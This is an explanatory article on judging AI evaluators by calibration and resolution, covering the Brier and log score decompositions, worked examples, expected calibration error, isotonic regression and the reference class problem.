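# Calibration and resolution in AI systems that judge uncertain questions

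## What an AI evaluator does and what the two criteria ask of it

An AI evaluator is an AI system that gives a probability, estimate, rating or verdict on a question whose answer is uncertain. Two criteria for judging such a system come from the study of weather forecasts. Calibration is how closely the probabilities the system gives to claims match how often those claims turn out true. Resolution is how much the share of true claims differs between groups that the system gives different probabilities. A system can do well on one criterion and badly on the other, so a user who checks only one may rely on the system too much or too little.

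Suppose a city council asks an AI system whether a new tram line will open on time in March 2028. The tunnelling is four months behind, and about one in seven past lines with a similar delay still opened on schedule. The system might answer, "Yes, I'm 99% sure, because the contractor has confirmed the date." The council could act on that answer, but it is overconfident, because the number is far higher than the record of similar lines supports. The system might instead answer that the line could open on time or could be late, depending on how the works proceed. That answer can't be proved wrong, and the council learns nothing from it. Or the system might answer, "The chance is about 15%. The line will most likely open between July and December 2028, because lines this far behind rarely catch up." This answer rules out a lot, and its number fits the record.

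Calibration and resolution are properties of a whole set of answers, so one outcome is very little evidence about either. If the trams do run in March, the 99% answer will look like the best of the three, but things with a 15% chance happen fairly often.

### Forecasting questions and evaluation questions

The tram question is a forecasting question because on a known date anyone can check whether the trams are running. "What will the country's GDP be next year?" is also one, because a statistical office will publish a figure. Five years after the opening, the council may ask how much good the line did. This is an evaluation question, and it is harder. Passenger numbers and house prices are on record, but the answer is the difference between the city as it is and the city as it would have been without the line, and nobody can observe the second city.

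Ozzie Gooen, who builds estimation tools at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, gives two examples of what an evaluator might estimate: how much economic benefit a project created and how useful a particular blog post is. He hopes that evaluation can work as "forecasting with extra steps". Forecasters have learned a fair amount about which procedures lead to accurate answers, and he wants to apply those procedures to more speculative questions. The extra steps require someone to choose which of a vast number of possible evaluations are worth running, manage the upset that verdicts on people's projects can cause, and decide what will count as the right answer, which Gooen considers harder here than with forecasts.

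A short post, *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, describes one way to handle this last step. A group starts predicting today what a trusted judge will say in ten years about how much a policy added to GDP, compared with a world without the policy. Their predictions can then be scored against the judge's verdict, as ordinary forecasts are scored against a published figure, but the group is now trying to match a judge who may be mistaken.

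The two kinds of question differ in whether an agreed procedure will produce the right answer without much further judgement. "Did the line open on time?" takes a minute to look up, but no register will ever contain the answer to "Will the line prove worth its cost?" Although the first question concerns the past and the second the future, the two kinds do not divide neatly that way. Many questions lie somewhere between them, and checking a claim in an article can mean anything from looking up a date to arguing over a definition.

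### The forms an answer can take

The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research distinguishes forecasts that give a single amount, a probability, or an outlook in words. It also classifies forecasts by "specificity", and the entries under that heading include a yes-or-no forecast of fog. AI evaluators produce all of these forms, as well as ratings.

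A probability suits a yes-or-no question and is simple to check once the outcomes are known. For a quantity, the evaluator can give an interval, such as an 80% chance that the tram line will cost between 1.1 and 1.6 billion. If the evaluator is calibrated, about 80% of such intervals will contain the true value. A rating, such as 7 out of 10 for the quality of a research paper, is harder to check because it is neither true nor false until someone defines what a 7 means, for example the average mark that expert reviewers would give. Text can give reasons, which a number can't, but someone has to convert phrases like "probably" or "it seems unlikely" into probabilities before anyone can test them for calibration.

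*Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) describes a working tool, presented as an experiment, that combines several of these forms. RoastMyPost runs a set of AI evaluators over a blog post or research document. One searches the web and gives a verdict on factual claims. Another finds predictions that the author stated as percentages, rewrites each as an explicit question, gets a separate probability from a language model and flags large differences between the two. A third reads the whole post and returns comments with a numerical review. *Appendix B — Grant Proposal*, a plan for testing AI reviews of research, also combines forms. It would compare AI ratings of papers with those of human experts and test whether the AI system's stated intervals around its ratings are calibrated.

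*LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "LLM evaluator" in a narrower sense, to mean a language model that grades the output of AI models. An AI evaluator in the wider sense may judge a tram line, a vaccine trial or a news report.

### Calibration and resolution in plain words

An evaluator is calibrated at 70% if about 70 in every hundred of the claims it gives that probability turn out to be true. It is calibrated overall if the same match holds at every probability it uses. An overconfident evaluator might give 95% to claims of which only 80% are true. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert describe calibration, which their field calls reliability, as the degree to which a user can take the stated probabilities at face value.

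Resolution measures how much the same groups differ in the share of claims that turned out true. If 90% of the claims given a high probability turned out true, 50% of those given a middling one, and 5% of those given a low one, the evaluator has high resolution. If about half the claims in every group turned out true, it has none, whatever probabilities it assigned. Resolution therefore depends on information about the individual case. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) defines mathematically what it means for one forecaster to be better informed than another, and proves that being better informed improves resolution.

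Both criteria grew out of a dispute among meteorologists about how to grade forecasts. The dispute had gone on for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed grading probability forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, now called the Brier score. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a grade that gave forecasters no reason to state something other than what they believed. Sanders (1963) then described probability forecasting as two tasks, sorting occasions into categories from less to more likely and labelling each category with a probability, and showed that Brier's score is the sum of a measure of each. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the score into calibration, resolution and the uncertainty of the events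 themselves. By the time of *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), the score was among the most widely used for rain probabilities, and the US National Weather Service was using a slightly modified version.

### Calibrated and useless, informative and wrong

Brier's own example shows that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. It covers ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another gets the best available score by saying 30% every time. This is the base rate, the share of all questions in a set whose answer is yes. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over these ten occasions because it rained 30% of the time. But a builder who wants to know which day to pour concrete gets the same number for wet and dry days, and could have found it in a table of past weather. The real forecasts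 in the example varied from one occasion to the next and scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The constant 30% would have scored 0.42.

In practice nobody knows the base rate of the coming period, so a forecaster without skill has to estimate it from past records. If that estimate had been 20%, the score would have been 0.44, hardly worse. Brier concluded that a good match between stated and observed probabilities does not by itself show that forecasts are useful. One also has to know how often the forecaster used each category, and the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 100%.

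The same weakness can go unnoticed in an AI fact checker. If 95% of the claims in a careful article are true, a checker that passes every claim is right 95% of the time and finds none of the errors. Aidan Kankyoku, an early user of RoastMyPost, made a similar complaint. On Kankyoku's own post, the tool mostly recognised true claims as true and marked some true ones as false, and almost none of the flags Kankyoku opened seemed to call for an edit. Gooen agreed that some of the checks were wrong, and the announcement warns of a significant rate of false alarms. This is one author's impression of one post, with a tool from December 2025, not a measurement. A measurement would compare how often flagged claims turn out to be false with how often passed claims do.

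The opposite failure is good sorting with bad labels. Brier also reported a series of 85 rain forecasts:

| Stated probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

Each category has an average of 17 forecasts, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern is fairly clear. It rained more often with each step up in the forecast, so the forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones. From 20% upward, though, the stated probabilities were too high, and many of the occasions forecast at "80% or more" stayed dry.

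Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. Anyone with the table could do this for the forecaster by reading "80% or more" as 50% and "60 to 79%" as 40%. Statisticians call this recalibration. It uses a mapping fitted on past results to replace each stated probability with a corrected one. Zhu and Ebert point out that such a correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. New labels do not change which days are in which category. After the correction, this forecaster would never give rain more than a 50% chance, which accurately reflects what the forecasts were worth. Brier thought some of the early criticism of the score at the Weather Bureau came from forecasters' disillusionment at how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

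An extreme case shows that the two criteria are independent. Imagine an AI fact checker that gives 5% to every true claim and 95% to every false one. Its resolution is as high as possible, but its calibration is terrible. Users who take its verdicts at face value will be wrong every time, though anyone who has seen its record can correct this by reversing each verdict. High resolution is therefore enough only when someone has a record of settled answers to similar questions and can use it to work out the correction. There may be no such record for the council's question about how much good its tram line did, in which case the council would have to rely on the evaluator's number as it stands.

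### Three meanings of "resolution"

The word "resolution" is confusing because people who work on forecasting use it for three unrelated things. It is best used in its statistical sense, which is how much outcomes differ between groups of questions with different stated probabilities.

People also use "resolution" to mean fineness of detail. In this sense, "in the second half of 2028" has higher resolution than "before 2035". A clearer word for this is specificity, which means how much an answer rules out. A system that names the exact opening day of every tram line is highly specific, but its dates may be no better than guesses. Another system may only say how likely each line is to open before 2030, yet be very good at distinguishing the lines that will from those that won't.

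Finally, on forecasting platforms, a question "resolves" when someone determines the right answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, which describes a system that writes forecasting questions and later works out the answers automatically. "Settlement" is a plainer term for this. A complaint that a forecasting tournament had "poor resolution" could mean that the forecasters failed to tell likely events from unlikely ones, that the questions allowed only coarse answers, or that the organisers settled the questions badly.

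Calibration has other names too. Murphy, like Zhu and Ebert, writes "reliability", and Sanders writes "validity". Sanders also uses "sharpness" for the sorting of cases, where the word now usually has a different meaning, given here with the other terms that a reader needs:

- Sharpness is how concentrated the stated forecasts are, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. An evaluator that says 1% or 99% at random is very sharp and has no resolution.
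- The reference frame of a stated certainty is the evidence, background assumptions, set of questions and way of settlement relative to which someone should read it. The 15% for the tram line presupposes the known delay, a particular group of earlier lines, and some understanding of what counts as open.
- The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, whereas with the Brier score lower is better.
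- A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. It is strictly proper if only the honest report is best.
- Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over groups of similar forecasts.

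## How a forecast score splits into calibration and resolution

A Brier score summarizes a set of forecasts in a single number. An evaluator that separates true claims from false ones well but assigns them inaccurate probabilities can get the same score as one whose probabilities are accurate but barely vary between claims. Murphy's 1973 identity distinguishes these cases by writing the score as calibration error, minus resolution, plus the uncertainty that comes from the base rate of the questions. This split shows what adjusting the probabilities afterward can repair.

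### Deriving the identity

Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of yes to each of N yes-or-no questions, using a limited number of different probabilities. Let y be 1 if the answer to a question turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Group k contains the nₖ questions that received the probability fₖ. Let oₖ be the share of yes answers in group k, and let b, the base rate, be the share among all N questions.

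The Brier score, BS, is the average of (f − y)² over all questions. It ranges from 0 to 1. Brier's formula added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which are equal, so his values are twice as large. The constant 30% forecast that scored 0.42 on his scale scores 0.21 on this one.

Start with a single group. Every question in it has the same stated probability, fₖ. A share oₖ of them turned out yes, and each of these contributes (1 − fₖ)². The rest turned out no, and each contributes fₖ². The average within the group is therefore

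oₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)fₖ² = (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

Both sides multiply out to fₖ² − 2fₖoₖ + oₖ. On the right, (fₖ − oₖ)² is the squared gap between the evaluator's stated probability and the observed frequency. The other term, oₖ(1 − oₖ), is the variance of the outcomes within the group and does not depend on fₖ. It is zero when the outcomes are all the same and largest when they split evenly.

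Now average over the groups, giving each a weight in proportion to its size. With Σ for a sum over all groups,

BS = Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² + Σ(nₖ/N)oₖ(1 − oₖ)

This is the split into labelling and sorting that Sanders had found ten years before Murphy. Murphy's version also compares each group with the whole set. The variance of all N outcomes is b(1 − b), and it must equal the variance inside the groups plus the variance between them, so

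Σ(nₖ/N)oₖ(1 − oₖ) = b(1 − b) − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)²

Substituting this into the line for BS gives the identity:

BS = Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

From left to right, the parts are calibration error, resolution and base-rate uncertainty. Resolution is subtracted because a lower Brier score is better. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every evaluator that answers the same set, but it makes Brier scores from different sets hard to compare. For example, if only 5% of the answers in a set are yes, a score of 0.10 is worse than the 0.0475 an evaluator would get by saying 5% every time.

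### A worked example with 100 questions

Take 100 questions, of which 40 have the answer yes. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Evaluator A gives 0.4 to every question. All the questions therefore fall into one group, whose share of yes answers equals both the stated probability and the base rate, so calibration error and resolution are both zero. The Brier score is 0.24.

Evaluator B gives 0.9 to 40 questions and 0.1 to the other 60:

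| Stated probability | Questions | True | Observed share | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.1225 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 10 | 0.167 | 0.0044 | 0.0544 |

Weighting the rows by 0.4 and 0.6 gives a calibration error of 0.0117 and a resolution of 0.0817, so the Brier score is 0.0117 − 0.0817 + 0.24 = 0.17. Scoring the questions directly gives the same result. B was on the right side of 80 questions, which contribute 0.01 each, and on the wrong side of 20, which contribute 0.81 each. The total is 17, and dividing it by 100 questions gives 0.17.

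A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident at both ends, yet B scores clearly better. B's resolution is about seven times its calibration error.

### What recalibration can and cannot change

Someone who has B's record can read every 0.9 as 0.75 and every 0.1 as 0.167. The calibration error then falls to zero and the score improves from 0.17 to 0.158. Relabeling can't improve the score further, because the formula for resolution uses the group sizes, the observed shares and the base rate, but not the stated probabilities. A one-to-one change of labels therefore leaves resolution unchanged. A change that isn't one-to-one can lower it. If someone maps both 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4, the groups merge and B's forecasts become the same as A's.

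*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* proves the general result that recalibrating an evaluator's output gives the best expected score of any forecast made from that output alone, even with the help of random numbers. The proof assumes that the true frequency behind each stated probability is known. In practice, that frequency is an estimate from past questions, so B's 0.75 will be somewhat off for the next hundred questions.

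Increasing resolution requires information that divides a group into claims that are more and less likely to be true. Suppose a second reader uses the same documents to split B's 60 unlikely claims into a group of 20, of which 9 are true, and a group of 40, of which 1 is true. With calibrated labels, resolution rises from 0.0817 to 0.1058 and the score falls to 0.134. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) extends the identity to cover such cases. It separates the loss from information that was available but not reflected in the forecast, here 0.024, from the uncertainty that remains with all of that information, here 0.134. A developer could reduce the 0.024 with a more careful evaluator but would need new evidence to reduce the 0.134.

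The limit applies only to changes to the final probability. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) adjusted language models at an earlier stage. They drew several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed a confidence for each group. Then they tuned the temperature, a single number that makes the model's choice of the next word more or less random without changing how it ranks the words. This improved both the calibration of the final confidences and how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The result is consistent with the theorem because a new temperature changes which answers the model produces and how they group, so the final confidences are not a relabelling of the old ones.

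### The same split for the log score

With its sign changed, the log score becomes a log loss, for which lower is better, as with the Brier score. In group k the average log loss is −oₖ ln fₖ − (1 − oₖ) ln(1 − fₖ). Two functions take the place of the variance and the squared gap. The entropy

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

is the average loss of a forecaster who states p when the true frequency is p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

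D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

is the extra loss from stating q when the true frequency is p. The group's average loss is H(oₖ) + D(oₖ‖fₖ), and the same averaging as before leads to

log loss = Σ(nₖ/N)D(oₖ‖fₖ) − Σ(nₖ/N)D(oₖ‖b) + H(b)

Evaluator A's log loss is 0.673, all of it from base-rate uncertainty. Evaluator B's log loss is 0.545, which is its calibration error (0.050) minus its resolution (0.178) plus the same base-rate uncertainty (0.673). Recalibration removes B's calibration error and lowers its loss to 0.495.

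Every proper score can be split this way. In the formula, the average penalty for stating the true frequency replaces H, and the extra penalty for stating something else replaces D. The extra penalty is never negative, because under a proper score nobody gains on average by stating anything but the true frequency. The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg derived a similar result for yes-or-no questions in the early 1980s, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* extends it to questions with any finite number of answers. Recent statistical work often uses other names for the same parts. The 2025 review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* uses "miscalibration", "discrimination ability" and "uncertainty".

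Every proper score can be split this way, but the sizes of the parts differ between scores, so the ranking of evaluators can differ too. Suppose B had said 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, with the same outcomes. Its Brier score would be 0.196, still better than A's 0.24, but its log loss would be 0.929, far worse than A's 0.673, because each of the 20 errors now adds a loss of 4.6. The sorting is the same in both cases, and only the penalty for the inaccurate probabilities changes. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) show the same effect in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, using simulated classifiers that tie on log loss and differ on the Brier score. They recommend log loss for high-stakes uses, where errors at extreme probabilities matter most.

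### Refinement, sharpness and AUC

Several other measures resemble resolution, and papers sometimes use them interchangeably. Simple changes to B's forecasts show how the measures differ. In the table, "B reversed" gives 0.1 where B gave 0.9, and 0.9 where B gave 0.1. "B at random" gives 0.9 to 40 questions and 0.1 to 60 without regard to their content, so 40% of each group is true.

| Evaluator | Brier score | Resolution | Refinement term | Sharpness (variance of forecasts) | AUC |
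|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.154 | 0.79 |
| B recalibrated | 0.158 | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.082 | 0.79 |
| B reversed | 0.65 | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.154 | 0.21 |
| B at random | 0.394 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.154 | 0.50 |

Refinement is the part of the score that remains after subtracting calibration error. It equals base-rate uncertainty minus resolution, so lower is better. Refinement and resolution always give the same ranking for evaluators that answer the same questions. They may not across different sets, because easy questions alone make refinement small. The evaluator that says 5% every time on a set with a 5% base rate has no resolution, but its refinement is 0.0475, much better than B's.

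DeGroot and Fienberg also used "refinement" for a comparison that needs no score. If two evaluators are calibrated, the first is at least as refined as the second if someone could imitate the second's forecasts by adding random noise to the first's. B recalibrated is more refined than A in this sense. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way. One evaluator may know more about vaccine trials and the other about tram lines, so that neither's forecasts can be imitated by adding noise to the other's. Which evaluator gets the better average score then depends on the questions and may depend on which score is used.

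One measure of sharpness is the variance of the stated forecasts. By that measure, "B at random" is exactly as sharp as B but has no resolution. For a calibrated evaluator, however, the variance of the forecasts equals the resolution, because the stated probabilities are the observed shares. Sharpness is therefore a fair sign of quality only after someone has checked calibration. Readers also have to check which formula "sharpness" refers to. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) follows Sanders in using the word for the refinement term, and some meteorologists have used it for resolution.

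AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure in machine learning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. B's 40 true and 60 false claims form 2,400 true-false pairs. The true claim has the higher probability in 1,500 pairs and the two tie in 800, so the AUC is 1,900/2,400, or 0.79. AUC depends only on how the claims are ranked, so dividing all of B's probabilities by ten would not change it.

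AUC differs from resolution in two other ways. First, AUC depends on direction, so reversing B's probabilities lowers it from 0.79 to 0.21 but leaves resolution unchanged. Second, AUC does not depend on the base rate. Suppose B detects true claims and raises false alarms at the same rates as before, but only 4 of the 100 claims are true. AUC stays at 0.79. B now gives its high probability to 19 claims, of which 3 are true, and resolution falls from 34% of the base-rate uncertainty to 8%. An AI fact checker can thus have a respectable AUC even when most of its alarms are false.

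### Bins and small samples

B used only two probabilities, so the groups were obvious. An AI evaluator may give 0.62 to one question and 0.637 to the next, and may never give the same probability twice. The formula then gives a misleading split, because each group contains one question and its observed share is 0 or 1. Resolution equals base-rate uncertainty, as if the evaluator had sorted the questions perfectly, and the entire Brier score appears as calibration error.

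The usual remedy is to group similar forecasts into bins, for example everything from 0.6 to 0.7. Murphy's identity is then no longer exact, because it ignores the differences between forecasts in the same bin. Wide bins can also hide errors. If half the forecasts in a bin are 0.82 and the events happen 92% of the time, and the other half are 0.88 and the events happen 78% of the time, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.85, so the bin shows no error.

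The number of bins is usually arbitrary, and it can determine the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted observed frequencies against stated probabilities for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. With 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, the same forecasts produced three drastically different curves. The ten-bin curve had a sharp spike at a stated probability of about 25%, which they attribute to a bin with too few forecasts.

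Narrow bins cause a further problem, because chance alone creates gaps between stated and observed frequencies. These gaps don't cancel, because squaring them or taking absolute values makes them all positive. For a perfectly calibrated evaluator, the calibration error in Murphy's formula averages Σfₖ(1 − fₖ)/N rather than zero. Suppose such an evaluator uses ten probabilities, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, on 100 questions. Its calibration error will average 0.017, more than overconfident B's 0.0117. With 10,000 questions, the average would be 0.00017. Chance also inflates measured resolution, because random differences between bins add to it.

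One safeguard is to compare B's results with what a calibrated evaluator would have shown. If B's 0.9 were accurate, about 36 of its 40 likely claims should have been true, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The actual 30 is more than three standard deviations lower, so the overconfidence is very probably real. Among the 60 unlikely claims, the expected number of true ones was 6, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and B had 10. That difference could be due to chance, and a correction from 0.1 to 0.167 might go too far. Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the same principle to the plot's diagonal, the line on which stated and observed frequencies are equal. They draw bands around it to show how much a calibrated forecaster's curve would vary by chance. The bands are based on the assumption that the questions are independent of one another, which is doubtful for, say, twenty questions about the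 same election.

### Letting the data choose the groups

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace fixed bins with isotonic regression, which assumes only that claims with a higher stated probability are true at least as often as claims with a lower one. The method sorts the forecasts by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower group has a larger share of true claims. Suppose the stated probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the answers are no, yes, no, no, yes and yes. The yes at 0.2 comes before a no at 0.35, so these two merge into a group in which half the answers are yes. The no at 0.4 then joins them because its share of yes answers is zero, and the group's share falls to one third. The other forecasts are already in order, so the corrected probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

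One can use these corrected probabilities to compute the parts of any proper score without bins. Calibration error is the score of the original forecasts minus that of the corrected ones. Resolution is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus that of the corrected forecasts. Neither can be negative, and the original score always equals the base-rate score plus calibration error minus resolution. If an evaluator uses only a few probabilities and the observed shares rise with them, the results equal Murphy's.

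The two methods give different results when the shares fall as the forecasts rise. For "B reversed", isotonic regression merges all the forecasts into one group at 0.4 and gives a resolution of zero, while Murphy's formula gives the same resolution as for B. Which result is better depends on whether anyone would think to read the verdicts backwards.

For the rain forecasts in Niamey, the method gives these results:

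| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Ensemble model with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Past rainfall records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Statistical model (logistic) | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The base-rate uncertainty is 0.244, so the European model, one of the best in the world, did worse than a constant forecast, mainly because it was poorly calibrated. It separated wet days from dry ones better than the forecast from past records did, and would have scored better than that forecast if its probabilities had been recalibrated. The model was therefore the better choice only for users who could correct its probabilities. The statistically corrected forecast in the second row had a better overall score but lower resolution.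 The correction did more than assign a new value to each of the model's rain probabilities, so it could lose information as well as gain it.

Differences of a hundredth or so over 86 days may well be chance, and the last column is optimistic because the correction was fitted to the same days on which it is judged. The six-question example shows the problem, since the method assigns a probability of 1 to forecasts of 0.6 and above based on two answers. Ferrer and Ramos warn that isotonic corrections overfit easily, and prefer a formula with few adjustable numbers, fitted on data outside the test. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, isotonic regression estimated the true frequencies more accurately than binning at every sample size. But those simulated forecasts were calibrated by construction, which guaranteed the rising curve that isotonic regression assumes.

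### Why ECE alone cannot rank evaluators

Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common calibration measure in machine learning, averages the absolute gaps between forecast and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. It is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.10 for B and zero for A. Ranking by ECE would therefore put A, which gives the same answer to every question, above B. After recalibration, B's ECE would also be zero, and the two would tie.

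Foster and Hart (2023) argue in *Calibeating* that a small calibration score is no evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can always make its score arbitrarily small. They recommend the Brier score for identifying experts because it also includes refinement.

People usually get around this by reporting accuracy or AUC alongside ECE, but Ferrer and Ramos think this is unsatisfactory. If one system has the lower ECE and the other has the higher accuracy, the two numbers do not determine which system to use, and there is no principled way to add them. The gaps in Murphy's formula are squared because the Brier score is a squared error. The absolute gap in ECE does not come from any proper score, so no overall score can be split into ECE and resolution.

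ECE also has all the problems of binning. With ten questions in each of ten bins, the perfectly calibrated evaluator described above would have an average ECE of about 0.10, the same as B. Ferrer and Ramos saw a milder form of this in a simulation with 400 cases, where ECE indicated slight miscalibration in forecasts that were calibrated by design. If a question has more than two possible answers, the common version of ECE checks only the probability the system gives to its top answer.

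They then tested real classifiers using normalised loss, which is log loss divided by the loss of a constant base-rate forecast, so a score of 1 is no better than the base rate. On a standard set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, ResNet-20, a recalibrated network, had an ECE of 0.8% and a normalised loss of 0.101. RepVGG-A2, which was not recalibrated, had four times the ECE, at 3.2%, but gave better probabilities overall, with a normalised loss of 0.092.

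Another system judged whether two voice recordings came from the same speaker. Its normalised loss was 1.97, about twice that of the constant forecast, although its ECE of 8.6% might seem moderate. Recalibration reduced the loss to 0.008, so nearly all of the original loss was calibration error. The system had distinguished same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs almost perfectly.

Ferrer and Ramos propose measuring calibration by fitting a correction on separate data, applying it, and recording how much the proper score improves. They call this improvement calibration loss. In the voice example, it is over 99% of the original score. The result depends on the correction, and a poor one will make an evaluator look better calibrated than it is. But calibration loss is in the same units as the overall score, and whoever computes it can then use the correction.

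They go further and argue that calibration measures should play no part in comparing finished systems, and that a proper score is enough. This seems right when two evaluators answer the same settled questions and users take the numbers as they are. But as the Niamey forecasts show, a single total is not enough for a user who can correct the numbers. That user also needs to know how much of a bad score is calibration error, because that part is easy to remove.

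## What a stated certainty is relative to

Two advisers with different information can give a city council different probabilities that a new tram line will open on time, and both can be right. Suppose one has read only the monthly progress reports and says 15%, while the other has also seen a signed order for a second tunnelling machine and says 40%. Among past lines with similar progress reports, 15% may have opened on time, and among those that also had such an order, 40% may have.

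A probability, like a speed, has a definite value only relative to something else, in this case the evidence, a set of similar questions, the assumptions and the way the question will be settled. The first adviser's 15%, for example, might be based on the progress reports up to May and on what happened with earlier lines that were about four months behind. It might also assume that the city doesn't cut the budget, and count the line as "open" if trams are carrying paying passengers by 31 March 2028.

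Readers don't want the whole frame spelled out beside every number. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on how to settle forecasts, relays Gooen's analogy with accounting, in which people can keep track of money without accounting standards but find it harder to communicate or agree about it. If evaluators shared conventions about evidence and settlement, they could leave most of the frame unstated.

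### Evidence

Let Y be 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no, and let F stand for what the evaluator knows about the question. E[Y|F] is the share of yes answers among all questions that look the same to someone who knows only F, and Var(Y|F) is the variance of the answers among them. The law of total variance is then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|F)] + Var(E[Y|F])

The variance of an outcome Y can be split using the evaluator's information F: Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|F)] + Var(E[Y|F]). The left side is the base-rate uncertainty. If the evaluator always states E[Y|F], the first term on the right is its expected Brier score and the second is its resolution. This is Murphy's decomposition with no calibration error. Better information moves variance from the first term to the second and leaves the sum unchanged.

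Such an evaluator is calibrated whatever F contains. The questions to which it gives 70% may have little in common, but 70% of each set of look-alikes among them are true, so 70% of the whole group are true.

Suppose half the questions are of a kind that is true 90% of the time, and the other half are of a kind that is true 10% of the time. The table shows four evaluators with different information about the questions.

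| What the evaluator knows | Stated probabilities | Expected Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A hint that points to the right kind 80% of the time | 0.74 or 0.26 | 0.192 | 0.058 |
| The kind | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The answer | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

All four are calibrated, yet they could give the same true claim 50%, 74%, 90% and 100%. A disagreement between two AI evaluators therefore doesn't prove that either is miscalibrated. Some philosophers hold that events such as radioactive decay have a chance that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, but few of the questions people ask AI evaluators are about such events.

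The evidence behind a number also affects how to combine it with others. Suppose two evaluators each have a hint that is right 80% of the time, the hints err independently, and both evaluators give a claim 0.74. Together, the hints support a higher number than the average of 0.74. Both hints point to the mostly true kind for 64% of claims that are of that kind and for 4% of claims that are not. The claim is therefore of the mostly true kind with probability 64/68, or 0.94, which makes it true with probability 0.85. If both evaluators had seen the same hint, 0.74 would be correct. The evaluators state the same numbers in either case, so a user has to know what evidence they used. Two language models trained on much the same text are probably closer to sharing a hint than to having independent ones.

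An AI evaluator's evidence is hard to specify exactly because it includes whatever the model absorbed in training, which nobody can list completely, as well as the documents in the user's request and any web pages the system found. If the training text contained the answer to a question, the model may be in the position of the table's last row. Its success on that question is then weak evidence of how it will do on questions that are still open. Careful tests of AI forecasters therefore use events that happened after the model's training data ends.

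### The set of questions

The 15% for the tram line comes from earlier lines with a similar delay, but there are several ways to decide what counts as similar. Suppose 100 lines have fallen about four months behind, and 15 of them still opened on time. Of the 20 delayed by tunnelling, 1 opened on time, and of the 5 that this contractor built, 2 did. The council's line belongs to all three groups, so the record seems to support 15%, 5% and 40%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

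The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That would rule out the contractor's five lines and favour the 5%, although one success in twenty is weak evidence too. His advice doesn't determine which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other. The ideal class here would be this contractor's delayed tunnelling projects, but there may be only one or none.

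Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too*, argues that the difficulty extends beyond definitions of probability as a frequency. Other accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, either face a version of the same problem or avoid it by being too uninformative to guide decisions. Part of his solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, "the probability that the line opens on time" is an incomplete phrase, like "the distance to the station", and the 5% given the tunnelling doesn't contradict the 40% given the contractor. Hájek concedes that people must still decide which probability to act on.

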